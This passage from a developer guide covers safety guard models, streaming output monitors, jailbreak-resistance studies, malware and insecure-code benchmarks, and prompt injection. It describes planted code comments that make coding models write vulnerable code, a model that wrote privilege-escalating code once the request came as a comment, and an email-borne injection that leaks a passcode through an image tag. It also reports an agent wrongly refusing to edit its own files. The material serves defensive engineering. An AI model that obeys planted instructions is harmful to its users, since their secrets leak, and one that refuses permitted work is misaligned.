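2. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts the list in light of all the other tokens, both earlier and later. "Latch" gets different numbers in a sentence about replacing one than in a sentence about forcing one.
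3. The encoder combines these lists into a single list that represents the whole exchange.
4. A final layer multiplies that list by weights it learnt from labelled examples. This gives one number for "harmful" and another for "harmless".

A standard formula turns the difference between the two numbers, *d*, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

If "harmful" comes out 2 higher than "harmless", the score is 0.88, and an app with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the reply. If it comes out 2 lower, the score is 0.12 and the app displays the reply.

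*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters and three final layers. The layers separately predict whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complies or refuses, and whether the reply is harmful. Separating these predictions helps because a refusal often repeats the request. For example, "I can't help you break into your neighbour's house" mentions a burglary but gives no help with one.

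A *generative guard* is a language model that writes its verdict as text. The software can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "harmful" as the score. Some generative guards, called *reasoning guards*, write an explanation of around 100 tokens before the verdict. Their developers expect this to make the verdict more accurate.

### Whether reasoning improves the verdict

Researchers usually compare guards by *F1*, which combines precision and recall (the detection rate) in one number:

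F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the invented test of 1,050 replies, the filter had 69% precision and 90% recall at the higher threshold, for an F1 of 78%. At the lower threshold, recall rose to 96% but precision fell to 44%, so F1 dropped to 61%.

F1 also depends on the share of harmful replies in the test. If the invented test had contained 1,000 harmful replies as well as 1,000 harmless ones, the same filter at the higher threshold would have scored 94 without being any better. Published tests usually contain a much larger share of harmful text than an app's ordinary traffic, so a guard's precision in the app will probably be lower than its published F1 suggests.

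Na tested whether reasoning helps by training the same small Llama model in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. One version learnt to write an explanation and then a verdict, and the other learnt to write only the verdict. Both had F1 scores of about 81.4. With a different model, T5, the version without explanations scored seven points higher. LeanGuard averaged 82.9, slightly above two published reasoning guards trained on the same examples. The guard with about 1 billion parameters scored 82.1, and the one with about 3 billion scored 82.5.

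The explanations seem to have had little effect on the verdicts. When Na had a reasoning guard write new explanations for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. Measurements also showed that the guard's internal state already leaned towards "harmful" near the start of the explanation.

Na estimates that LeanGuard uses about a hundredth of the compute of a reasoning guard, assuming that the reasoning guard reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. Most software stores the earlier results and reuses them. A reasoning guard that did this and wrote 100 tokens about a 500-token exchange would do only about four times as much arithmetic as LeanGuard, mainly because it is a bigger model. It would still take much more than four times as long, because it has to write the tokens one after another.

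LeanGuard's 82.9 is also an average over three tasks: judging requests, judging replies and recognising refusals. The scores on replies matter most for an output filter, and these were mixed. On one set of replies, from the HarmBench benchmark, LeanGuard scored 81.6 and the smaller reasoning guard scored 84.5.

The guards differed more when Na set both to flag just 1% of harmless text. LeanGuard then detected 44.8% of the harmful text and the reasoning guard 10.1%. The reasoning guard scored nearly everything close to 0 or 1, so its scores did little to separate the most clearly harmful cases from the rest. LeanGuard is the better choice at that setting, but it still missed more than half of the harmful text, despite an F1 of 82.9.

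Two of Na's other results are encouraging for teams that want to train a guard on their own policy. The encoder still scored 81.4 when trained on a quarter of the examples, and 80.6 when 30% of the labels were deliberately made wrong. But those errors were random. If reviewers consistently labelled crime fiction as harmful, the guard would learn to block it.

LeanGuard matched the smaller reasoning guard while reading at most 512 tokens, roughly 380 English words. Na points out that most of the public tests are short or have the decisive content near the start. An attacker could ask for a long, harmless introduction before the burglary plan, and a guard that read only the first 512 tokens would miss it. A developer can prevent this by checking long replies in overlapping pieces.

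Having the guard model write out its reasoning may still be worthwhile for a policy that takes several steps to apply, such as one that depends on the user's age, the app's purpose and an earlier message. Reviewers can also read the explanation, but it may not give the real reason for the verdict if the verdict was already determined before the guard wrote the explanation.

### What fits on a phone

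At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so LeanGuard's parameters need about 0.8 GB of memory. At 4 bits they need about 0.2 GB. An on-device model with 3 billion parameters takes about 1.5 GB at 4 bits, so an encoder would be a modest addition.

The delay a guard adds depends on the handset. The best measurements come from *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025), an encoder guard for phones that does a slightly different job. The team built it after their earlier work found that small models answered clearly harmful questions. It took about 135 milliseconds on average across a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, a delay few users would notice.

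LiteLMGuard checks only the user's prompt to determine whether the model should answer it. In tests with seven small models, it cut unsafe replies by at least 87% on average. It would not stop the bagel recipe with nuts in it, because the request for a recipe is harmless. Still, its speed suggests that an encoder could check replies on a phone. Checking a reply with LeanGuard might take several tenths of a second, because replies are usually longer than prompts and LeanGuard is larger than the standard versions of ELECTRA, the encoder inside LiteLMGuard.

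Generative guards are much slower. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate a phone's apps. Before each tap or entry, the guard examines the screen and the proposed action, writes a short rationale and decides whether to block it. A version with 2 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, took a median of 4.7 seconds per decision on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a processor for high-end phones. It used 3.67 GiB of memory, nearly half of what a phone with 8 GB has. A version with 1.6 billion parameters needed only 1.10 GiB but took 5.6 seconds.

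A delay of nearly five seconds per reply would make a chatbot too slow to use, and it would add 47 seconds to a ten-step task. Even so, shortening the guard's rationale had reduced the median delay from 5.9 seconds. The guard stopped practically the same share of violations with the short rationale (71.4%) as with the long one (71.0%), but it interrupted more harmless tasks (14.3%, against 10.5%). Compression itself lowered the share of violations stopped by at most 1.4 percentage points.

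Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large cloud model, was more accurate. It stopped 95.5% of the violations, interrupted 7.6% of harmless tasks and took 5.1 seconds, but it required sending every screen to a server. Because those screens can show bank balances and private messages, some developers will accept a less accurate guard that keeps them on the phone.

MobileGrail helps with messages that look normal but go to the wrong person, such as a passcode sent to a stranger. It keeps a running record of what the user authorised, separate from any instructions that appeared on the screen. In one example, the agent looks up a payment recipient's number in WhatsApp and several steps later selects somebody else. The guard can flag the mistake because its record still contains the correct number, which no longer appears in the recent screenshots.

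Zhang and colleagues tested this with 35 pairs of identical actions, where the user had authorised only one action in each pair. The guard classified both actions correctly in 22 pairs when it had a record of what the user had authorised, and in 7 pairs when it didn't. Because it failed on more than a third of the pairs even with the record, an app should probably still ask the user to confirm a payment.

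In a separate trial on 110 tasks, the guard reduced fully successful attacks on an agent from 13 to 3. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because each block came with feedback that let it return to the user's request. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since the benchmark counts an attack that the guard interrupts as partly successful.

On current phones, an encoder is the practical choice for checking every reply. A generative guard makes more sense before an occasional action with serious consequences, such as sending money, because users may not mind waiting a few seconds.

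### Guards for local languages

A guard trained on English may fail on the language an app's users write. People in Singapore, for example, often use Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil words, sometimes in one sentence. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that the Singapore government uses to screen both prompts and replies.

LionGuard 2 uses an *embedding model*, which OpenAI runs as a cloud service, to turn the text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier with 850,000 parameters then scores those numbers. The classifier takes up 3.2 MB and retrains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so a team could update it whenever the policy changed.

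On a Singlish benchmark, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88. Amazon's commercial filter came next with 70, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 64. The comparison favours LionGuard 2 somewhat, because the benchmark uses the same harm categories as LionGuard 2. Random misspellings and changes of case lowered LionGuard 2's score by 1.5 points and OpenAI's by about 12. This difference matters for crafted inputs because misspelling is one of the simplest ways to disguise them.

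The training data accounted for most of the difference in scores. A classifier trained only on public English data averaged 45, while one with the same design trained only on comments from Singaporean websites averaged 80. Adding the English data to the local comments raised the average by about one point. Training on local comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil made the guard worse. The researchers suspect that the translations lost some of the abuse or its context. A team that releases its app in a new language should collect real examples from native speakers before it pays for machine translation.

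LionGuard 2 remained weak on Tamil, with an F1 of 67 on the same benchmark, compared with 73 for Google's commercial filter. It was also less reliable at identifying the type of harm than at detecting harm. Most of its training texts were online comments, so developers using it as an output filter should test it on their own model's replies.

The design doesn't suit an offline app, because the text has to go to OpenAI before the classifier can score it. A developer could replace the cloud service with an open embedding model, but the three that Tan and colleagues tried scored only 45 to 61 on the Singlish benchmark.

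### Training a guard from a written policy

LionGuard 2 was trained mostly on comments people had posted. A new app has no such collection, and developers don't want to gather thousands of real plans for chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues instead trained Anthropic's classifiers on artificial examples. They began with a *constitution*, a list in ordinary language of what content is permitted and forbidden. For chemistry, permitted content includes explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content includes ways to acquire restricted ones.

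A language model without safety training wrote requests for each entry, along with harmless and harmful replies. The researchers then created more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreaks. They also included harmless text from other sources so the classifiers wouldn't flag everything that looked scientific. An app team could use its own policy and borderline examples in the same way, but it would need a model that would write the harmful replies.

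In automated tests on chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had only its safety training, and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers added. The researchers had removed attempts that failed even on a model without safety training, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often jailbreaks work in general. The reduction is still large, and it extends to types of jailbreak missing from the training data.

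The classifiers increased compute by 23.7%. They also raised the share of real conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so such a filter would disrupt a chemistry tutoring app more than a diary app. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so judging a filter requires knowing its false alarm rate as well as its resistance to attack.

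Larger classifiers did better in these tests. A version small enough for a phone would probably be weaker, even with the same training data.

### Using a cheap check before an expensive one

Most replies are obviously harmless, so running an accurate but expensive guard on all of them is wasteful. A *two-stage* filter runs a cheap check on every reply and sends only the suspicious ones to the expensive guard. If the cheap check costs 1 unit, the expensive one costs 50, and the cheap check flags 5% of replies, the average cost per reply is

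1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units.

Running the full guard on every reply would take 50 units of compute per reply, about 14 times as much as running it only on the replies that the first check flags. The saving shrinks as the first check flags more replies. If it flagged 20% of them, the average would rise to 11 units per reply.

Many false alarms are acceptable in the lightweight first check, because a flagged reply only gets a closer look from the second guard. But the first check must miss few harmful replies, since any reply it passes skips the second guard. If the first check flags 95% of harmful replies and the second confirms 90% of those, the whole filter detects 85.5%.

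Some users can also wait much longer than the average. If an encoder took 0.15 seconds to check each reply and sent one in 20 to a generative guard that took 5 seconds, the average delay would be 0.4 seconds, but one user in 20 would wait more than 5 seconds.

Cunningham and colleagues used this design to reduce the computation that Anthropic's classifiers need. Their first stage is a *linear probe*, which uses numbers that the guarded model already computes while it writes, so it needs no second model. The probe multiplies those numbers by learnt weights and adds up the results, much like the final layer of an encoder guard. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

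A single odd word can produce a high score, so the system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens. When the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and combines the probe's and classifier's results into a final score. In a month of real traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges reached this second stage.

Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they made different mistakes. Apple's comparison with Swiss cheese depends on that difference. Two separate classifiers of different sizes made mistakes that were more alike, and combining them helped less.

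The researchers compared four systems, giving compute relative to their version of the older design:

| System | Compute | Serious weaknesses attackers found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
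| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe system had the lowest rate of weaknesses, but one weakness is too few to show that it is safer than the two systems above it. At their rate, attackers would have found about two in the same number of attempts. The saving in compute is much clearer. (That it comes to 3.5%, like the 3.5 units in the example, is a coincidence.)

The attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the probe system, but none found a jailbreak that got all eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The probe system could still be broken, since the system with two ordinary classifiers had passed the same test before experts working outside the reward programme broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

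The 0.05% refusal rate is about one exchange in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% that Sharma's team reported, but the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of exchanges, so most of the improvement can't be due to the probe.

These systems screen for content that would help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a narrow subject that ordinary users seldom raise. A filter that also screened for bullying and dieting advice would encounter many more borderline replies and would probably have a higher refusal rate.

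A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers. A developer who ships an open model with the app, or runs one on a server, can train a probe for it. The probe needs very little memory, which would be a great advantage on a phone. Cloud services generally return only text, so a developer who uses one needs a separate guard for the first stage.

### How much of a reply to hold back

A guard is most accurate when it can read the whole reply, but the user then has to wait for the model to finish. At 20 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a phone, a 400-token reply takes 20 seconds to write. If the app instead releases each sentence once the guard has checked it, a 25-token first sentence is ready for the guard after 1.25 seconds.

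| What the app holds back | Wait at 20 tokens a second | Wait at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 400-token reply | 20 seconds | 4 seconds |
| One 25-token sentence | 1.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| One token | 0.05 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

The guard's own running time adds to the delay. Holding back a whole reply until the guard has checked it is reasonable when replies are short, as in the diary app, where the model asks one question at a time. A long bedtime story needs a guard that can judge unfinished text.

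### Checking every token

An ordinary guard does badly on unfinished replies. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter guard on complete replies and then ran it after every token. It wrongly flagged 37% of harmless replies. The guard had learnt to judge finished text, and each new token gave it another chance to raise a false alarm.

Li and colleagues' alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual words. To make the labels, they collected more than 43,000 replies and the requests behind them, split the replies into sentences and had a language model label each sentence. They discarded replies whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole reply, which left about 29,000. In each harmful sentence, they marked the words that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful and left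 words such as "of" and "the" unmarked.

This method is crude and would mark "window" and "Tuesday" as harmful in a sentence from a burglary plan. The monitor can still learn that "window" is usually harmless, because it scores each word together with the request and everything before it. The researchers tried two subtler ways of finding the harmful words but rejected both after reading the results.

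During training, the monitor also classifies each complete reply, and a penalty discourages contradictions, such as labeling a reply harmful but none of its tokens. In use, the monitor scores only the newest token and stops the reply after a set number of harmful ones, *k*. As *k* rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. A children's app might use a low *k* and a customer-service app a higher one.

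The monitor had an F1 above 95, averaged over harmful and harmless replies, and stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average. The largest version wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless replies, while the ordinary guard of the same size flagged 37%. The test replies came from the same collection as the training replies, so the monitor may do worse on an app's own traffic.

Stopping a 400-token reply at 18% still lets the user read about 72 tokens if the app displays each one immediately. This hardly matters for a burglary plan if the useful part comes later, but an insult may do its damage in the first few words.

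### Checking sentence by sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning to be classified reliably. Their guard checks everything the model has written so far at the end of each sentence. The app hides each new sentence until the guard approves it. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so the check seldom adds to the user's wait.

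One estimate of the added delay is based on replies averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 short pieces that each take the guard 36 milliseconds to check. If the model stopped writing during each check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds in total. If it kept writing, only the last check would add delay, 36 milliseconds, as long as the model took longer to write a piece than the guard took to check one. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes pieces faster than the guard can check them, and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds.

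A guard model like SentGuard is harder to run on a phone. It has 4 billion parameters, more than the iPhone's built-in model had in 2025, and a guard on the phone may have to share a processor with the model it is checking, which would slow both down. A small encoder that runs once per sentence would be more realistic.

Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences. On one of these sets, training on unfinished replies raised the share flagged within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

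SentGuard also flagged 7.4% of harmless replies at some point. Some of the collections contain harmless replies about sensitive subjects, so the rate in an ordinary app could be lower. But repeated checks make false alarms more likely in any app. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a reply with 16 checks would have a 7.7% chance of at least one. The checks aren't independent, because each one covers the earlier sentences again, but a team should still measure false alarms per reply and not per check.

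### Predicting where a reply is heading

A guard can also try to act before the harmful part appears. If a reply begins "Here is a timed plan for getting into", nothing in it is dangerous yet, but the rest probably will be. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called StreamGuard to read an unfinished reply and estimate how harmful its likely continuations are.

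The training scores came from replies cut off at many points. For each point, four language models wrote four continuations each, an existing guard scored the 16 completed replies, and the average became the target. If 12 of the 16 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the original reply turned out to be harmful, because most continuations of it are harmless.

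Anthropic's 2025 reply classifier makes a similar prediction, but its training labelled every point in a harmful reply "harmful", including the first word. Kavumba and colleagues object that this treats innocent openings as dangerous. Cunningham's team dealt with the problem in their probe by giving most weight during training to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe is therefore not penalised for classifying a harmless opening as harmless.

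The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence. It flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. A leading guard of the same size that looks for the point where a reply becomes harmful flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged roughly 4.5% of harmless replies that resembled harmful ones.

In 91% of the test replies, however, the first sentence was already harmful. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well prediction works when a story becomes harmful halfway through, which is where it should be most useful.

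Smaller versions did well, which is promising for phones. One with about 1 billion parameters was on time in 92.3% of cases and missed 3.5%, and it wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless replies. A version with 0.3 billion parameters caught nearly as many harmful replies but wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless ones. The guards that the researchers timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, although a phone would probably need longer.

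A guard that predicts whether an unfinished reply will become harmful may stop one that would have turned out to be harmless. For example, an answer that starts by describing how burglars choose a house may go on to explain how to deter them. A reviewer who later examines the blocked fragment will find nothing forbidden in it and can't know how it would have ended.

If the app shows each token immediately, the user may also have read most of a harmful sentence before an "on time" alarm comes. Holding back one sentence would solve this and add little delay. For long text replies, it makes sense to release one approved sentence at a time, using a guard trained on unfinished text, and to check the complete reply before releasing the last sentence. The final check can catch a plan whose separate steps looked harmless before the user sees how it ends.

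## Checking generated code for malware and vulnerabilities

A guard model that blocks a burglary plan may pass the code for the chess club's login page, because the code's wording is harmless. The harm comes from what the code does when it runs. The difficulty is judging the code's purpose in the case of malware, such as the family calendar, and finding the flaw in the case of insecure or *vulnerable* code, such as the login page.

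Published tests often mix up malware and vulnerabilities. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 collections of prompts that test whether models refuse to write malware. It excludes several "code security" benchmarks because they measure flaws in ordinary code. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write an insecure login page, so a team needs separate results for each problem.

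### How often models write malware

Three of the benchmarks in the review date from 2025:

| Benchmark | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 requests for malware, plain and with 11 kinds of disguise, on 29 models | Models refused 61% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones |
| MOCHA | Requests for 13 kinds of malware, some split into harmless-looking steps, on 20 models | Average refusal rates ran from 13% to 54.5% for closed models and from 2.5% to 49% for open ones |
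| JAWS-Bench | Requests to coding agents, on seven models | Agents accepted 61% of written requests; 71% to 75% of attacks succeeded when the agent had partly written malware to finish |

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to produce anything dangerous. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), the MalwareBench paper, reports that about half of the disguised requests produced malicious content, so roughly a tenth got neither a refusal nor anything harmful. In JAWS-Bench, only 27% of the written requests led to code that ran from start to finish.

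How often models refused depended on the form of the request. Models in MalwareBench refused 67% of detailed requests but only 47% of rough ones, perhaps because the details made the purpose obvious. In RMCBench, an older benchmark, models refused 40% of requests that described the malware in words and 12% of those that supplied code to work on. Tests of a coding app should therefore include half-finished programs.

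Young and Moody also mention their own unpublished tests of 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all requests to explain a harmful topic, but their refusal rates for matching requests for a working program were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. Most policies call for the opposite, since an explanation of how spyware works helps people defend themselves. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) warns that a single refusal rate for both kinds of request hides this difference, and that blocking both would harm education and defensive work.

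None of the 13 collections reports a standard measure of agreement between the people or models that labelled the refusals. The rates are also not comparable between benchmarks, and the models in the table are at least a year old.

### Judging what code is for

A program that copies text messages to another phone could be a backup tool or spyware, and the copying code might be identical in both. A policy can make it easier to tell them apart by listing features that legitimate software seldom needs, such as hiding its icon, suppressing the notice that tells the phone's owner about the copying, or blocking its own removal. A program with any of these features would break the policy, whatever the requester claimed.

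Models also raise false alarms about harmless code. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do machine-learning research, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for someone else's possibly malicious code and refused to edit them. The researchers then told every agent that the files belonged to it. Attackers in the Cisco Talos logs made a similar claim about their targets, so a filter can't treat such a claim as proof.

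A malicious request can sometimes look harmless on its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that calls a language model while running. One program, which Russian state hackers used against Ukraine, requested commands for listing a computer's details and copying documents, but an administrator might request the same commands. Providers therefore monitor accounts as well as individual replies. The program probably used stolen access tokens, which is another reason to keep an app's key off the phone.

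### Malicious code that nobody requested

In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency. The script sent his wallet's private key to a fraudulent server, and he lost about $2,500 within half an hour. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub and other sites that programmers trust. Models may learn the addresses of such services from their training data and repeat them.

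To measure the problem, the researchers turned the contents of known scam sites into ordinary-sounding coding requests. Four models from 2024 included a malicious address in 4.2% of the resulting programs. The researchers then tried 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code on seven models from 2025, which did so in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases. Most users would encounter the problem much less often, because even the 4.2% comes from requests modelled on scams, and the second test used only the worst of those requests.

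The guard models that Chen and colleagues tried helped little. To a guard model, both the request and the program would look normal except for one bad web address. The researchers recommend extracting every web address from generated code and checking it against databases of known scams. This is easy and worth doing, but the databases are incomplete. The researchers found scam sites that were missing from the databases they started with, and a major database later confirmed and added 62 of them.

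The malware benchmarks provide even less evidence about guards, because they measure the model that writes the code. A team that relies on a guard to recognise malware should test that guard on malicious programs and on legitimate ones that do similar things, such as backup and parental-control tools.

### How often ordinary code has holes

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to write secure code. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that models default to the insecure option unless the developer states what security the code needs.

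Content filters are also unreliable at detecting insecure code. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on exchanges involving insecure code, giving them both the request and the reply. LLM Guard flagged 30% of the insecure cases and 2.5% of the harmless ones. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 71% of the insecure cases but also 60% of the harmless ones, so its flags did little to distinguish between them.

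Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) measures how often AI models write insecure code. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gave 11 models 80 functions to complete in Python, JavaScript, C# and Java. Each function could be completed securely or insecurely, and the prompt didn't mention security. On average, 44% of the results contained a known flaw. GPT-5.5 did best, with 32%. Across all the models Veracode has tested, those with fewer than 20 billion parameters did nearly as well as those with more than 100 billion.

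The type of flaw mattered more than the model. Models wrote secure code in 83% of the tasks involving *SQL injection*, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. They did so in only 15% of the tasks involving *cross-site scripting*, in which a web page runs an attacker's text as code. Veracode's explanation is that a model can learn one safe way to write a database query and use it everywhere. Preventing cross-site scripting requires knowing where a piece of text came from, and a model given only a single function often lacks that information.

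Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. Every task was also designed to give the model a chance to introduce a vulnerability, so 44% isn't the rate for everyday code. But *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), a university study, also found vulnerabilities in code from all seven models it tested, and most of them were critical or severe.

Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, tested 27 models and coding tools with 730 requests worded like a programmer's normal messages, 64 of them about mobile apps. Of the resulting programs, 31.6% had an exploitable flaw and no meaningful protection against it (the study's introduction gives 34.3%). The software around a model made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% for security when called directly, 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, and 83.8% in Codex with a set of security instructions.

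Asking for secure code had mixed results. Such prompts improved Anthropic's models by 5 to 7 points but made four of the five locally run open models worse. In *GoodVibe* (2026), a paper on training models to write safer code, however, a one-line request for security raised the average share of safe Java programs from 59% to 75% across six open models. A developer who ships an open model should measure whether such a prompt helps before relying on it.

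### Code for phones

Few studies test generated code in the languages used for phone apps. Many Android apps use Java, which did worst of the four languages Veracode tested, with only 30% of tasks completed securely. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) looked at how models use Java's built-in security functions, such as those for encryption. GPT-5.5 misused them in 37% of its valid programs and Llama-3.3-70B in 59%. Every valid program that Llama wrote to check a server's certificate or name contained a mistake of a kind that could let an app send a user's password to an impostor.

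For Swift, the main language of iPhone apps, *GoodVibe* reports that the six open models it tested gave safe answers 27% of the time before the extra training. This figure is weak evidence because a judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters did the scoring. Also, at least one of the paper's C++ requests asks for a program that overflows its memory, which hardly tests whether a model writes safe code by default.

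Complete applications give attackers more places to look for vulnerabilities. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined deployed applications, mostly for the web, that programmers had built largely by instructing AI agents. It found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them.

### Planted text that weakens code

A coding assistant reads comments in files its user has downloaded, and those comments can contain indirect prompt injections. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave ten open models 700 unfinished Python web functions, each with a comment describing an insecure way to finish it. Between 77% and 92% of the completed functions had a flaw of at least medium severity. On 700 ordinary tasks, the rate was 2% to 5%.

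The comments didn't cause all of that difference. Nearly every function in the first set handled untrusted input in a risky place, while few of the ordinary tasks gave the model a chance to write a serious flaw. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this. The prompt also told the model to complete the parts that the comments marked, so following the comments was the task. The experiment shows that these models seldom object to an insecure instruction, but it doesn't measure how often a comment in a downloaded file would override what the user wanted.

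One example suggests why safety training doesn't help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused when the researchers asked it directly for code that would let users change their own administrator settings, but it wrote the code when the same request appeared as a comment marking unfinished work.

### Parsing and scanning

A coding app can start with checks that need little computing power and run more demanding ones only on code that passes. The least demanding is to *parse* the code, or check that it follows the grammar of its language. Parsing catches replies that broke off halfway, and scanners need its result. It is almost no help in judging safety, though, since 99.9% of the programs in Veracode's tests were valid and nearly half were insecure.

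*Static analysis* examines code without running it. The simplest scanners look for known weak patterns, such as an outdated method of encryption. *Taint analysis* instead follows data through the program and raises an alarm if text from a user reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command, without any cleaning on the way. Munir and colleagues measured how many of the vulnerable programs from their experiment each kind of check flagged:

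| Check | Vulnerable programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Bandit, a scanner for Python | 21% |
| Taint analysis | 32% |
| A small language model as judge | 71% |
| All three together | 78% |

The true detection rates may be lower. The researchers labelled programs automatically, counting one as vulnerable if any of five detectors flagged it, and these three checks were among the five. The figures therefore leave out any flaw that all five detectors missed. When the researchers excluded the checks under test from the reference set, the combined rate fell to 74.5%.

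Scanners also have no information about an app's rules. If the chess club's website lets any member read any other member's address, the code may contain no weak pattern, and a scanner could detect the flaw only if it had a rule that addresses are private.

### Checking packages and addresses

Most programs import packages, which are software that other people have published. Models sometimes invent package names. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from a software security non-profit, warns that a programmer who looks for an invented package may download malware if an attacker has published it under that name.

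Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. An app could compare each import with a list of packages and versions the team has approved, and warn the user about any others. It could also run the scam-address check at this stage. Neither check detects a genuine package with a newly discovered flaw unless the team keeps its list up to date.

Models also invent functions and settings that real packages don't have. A compiler will usually catch an invented function. An invented setting is more dangerous because some programs ignore settings they don't recognise, so a line that appears to turn on encryption might do nothing.

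### Running the code in isolation

The next check is to run the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no access to real accounts or data. *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written Android apps, shows how to automate this. Its software compiles the generated files into an app, installs the app on an emulator (a simulated phone), and runs prepared tests. It then feeds the app unexpected input to check for crashes. A phone can't easily do this itself, so an app that runs its model offline may have to skip this check or delay it until the user next connects.

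Tests that check whether a program works often miss security holes. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the programs that worked correctly still had exploitable vulnerabilities. A security test has to try what an attacker would try, such as logging in with the wrong password or requesting another user's record. Malware can also pass tests if it does nothing until a certain date.

The sandbox needs firm limits on time, memory and storage because the model may not refuse requests to exceed them. CIRCLE, a benchmark in Young and Moody's review, tested how seven commercial models that run their own code respond to requests to use up a computer's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%.

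### Human review

A person can notice problems that depend on what the program is for, such as the members' addresses. But the man who lost his cryptocurrency debugged the script several times before running it, without noticing that it sent away his private key. Munir and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code yet felt more confident about it.

The team behind a coding app can't read every program, and many of its users can't read code, but the app can show users which parts need attention. For a login page, it could mark the lines that handle passwords and explain in plain language what the code does with the passwords. Someone with security experience should review code for logins, payments or personal records before other people depend on it, even if it has passed every automated check.

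### Replies that the app interprets

An app can run code written by its model even if it never offers to write code for users. OWASP uses the term *improper output handling* for passing a model's text to another component without checking it first. The component might be a web page, a database or the phone's file system, and each treats certain characters as instructions. Anyone who can influence the model's reply can then influence that component too.

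Suppose the mail assistant displays its summaries in a *web view*, a browser window inside the app. Its Android code puts the reply straight into a page:

```kotlin
val page = "<p>$reply</p>"
webView.loadDataWithBaseURL(null, page, "text/html", "utf-8", null)
```

One morning, an instruction planted in an email makes the model add an image tag to its summary:

```html
Lunch is at noon. <img src="...">
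```

The dots stand for an address on the attacker's server, with the user's one-time passcode at the end. When the web view tries to load the image, it sends the passcode to the server. The user sees a broken image at most. Turning off JavaScript would not prevent this, because a page can load an image without it. If JavaScript is on, a planted script could do more, such as replacing the summary with a fake login form.

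The repair is to *escape* the reply, which means replacing the characters that have a special meaning in a web page:

```kotlin
val safeReply = TextUtils.htmlEncode(reply)
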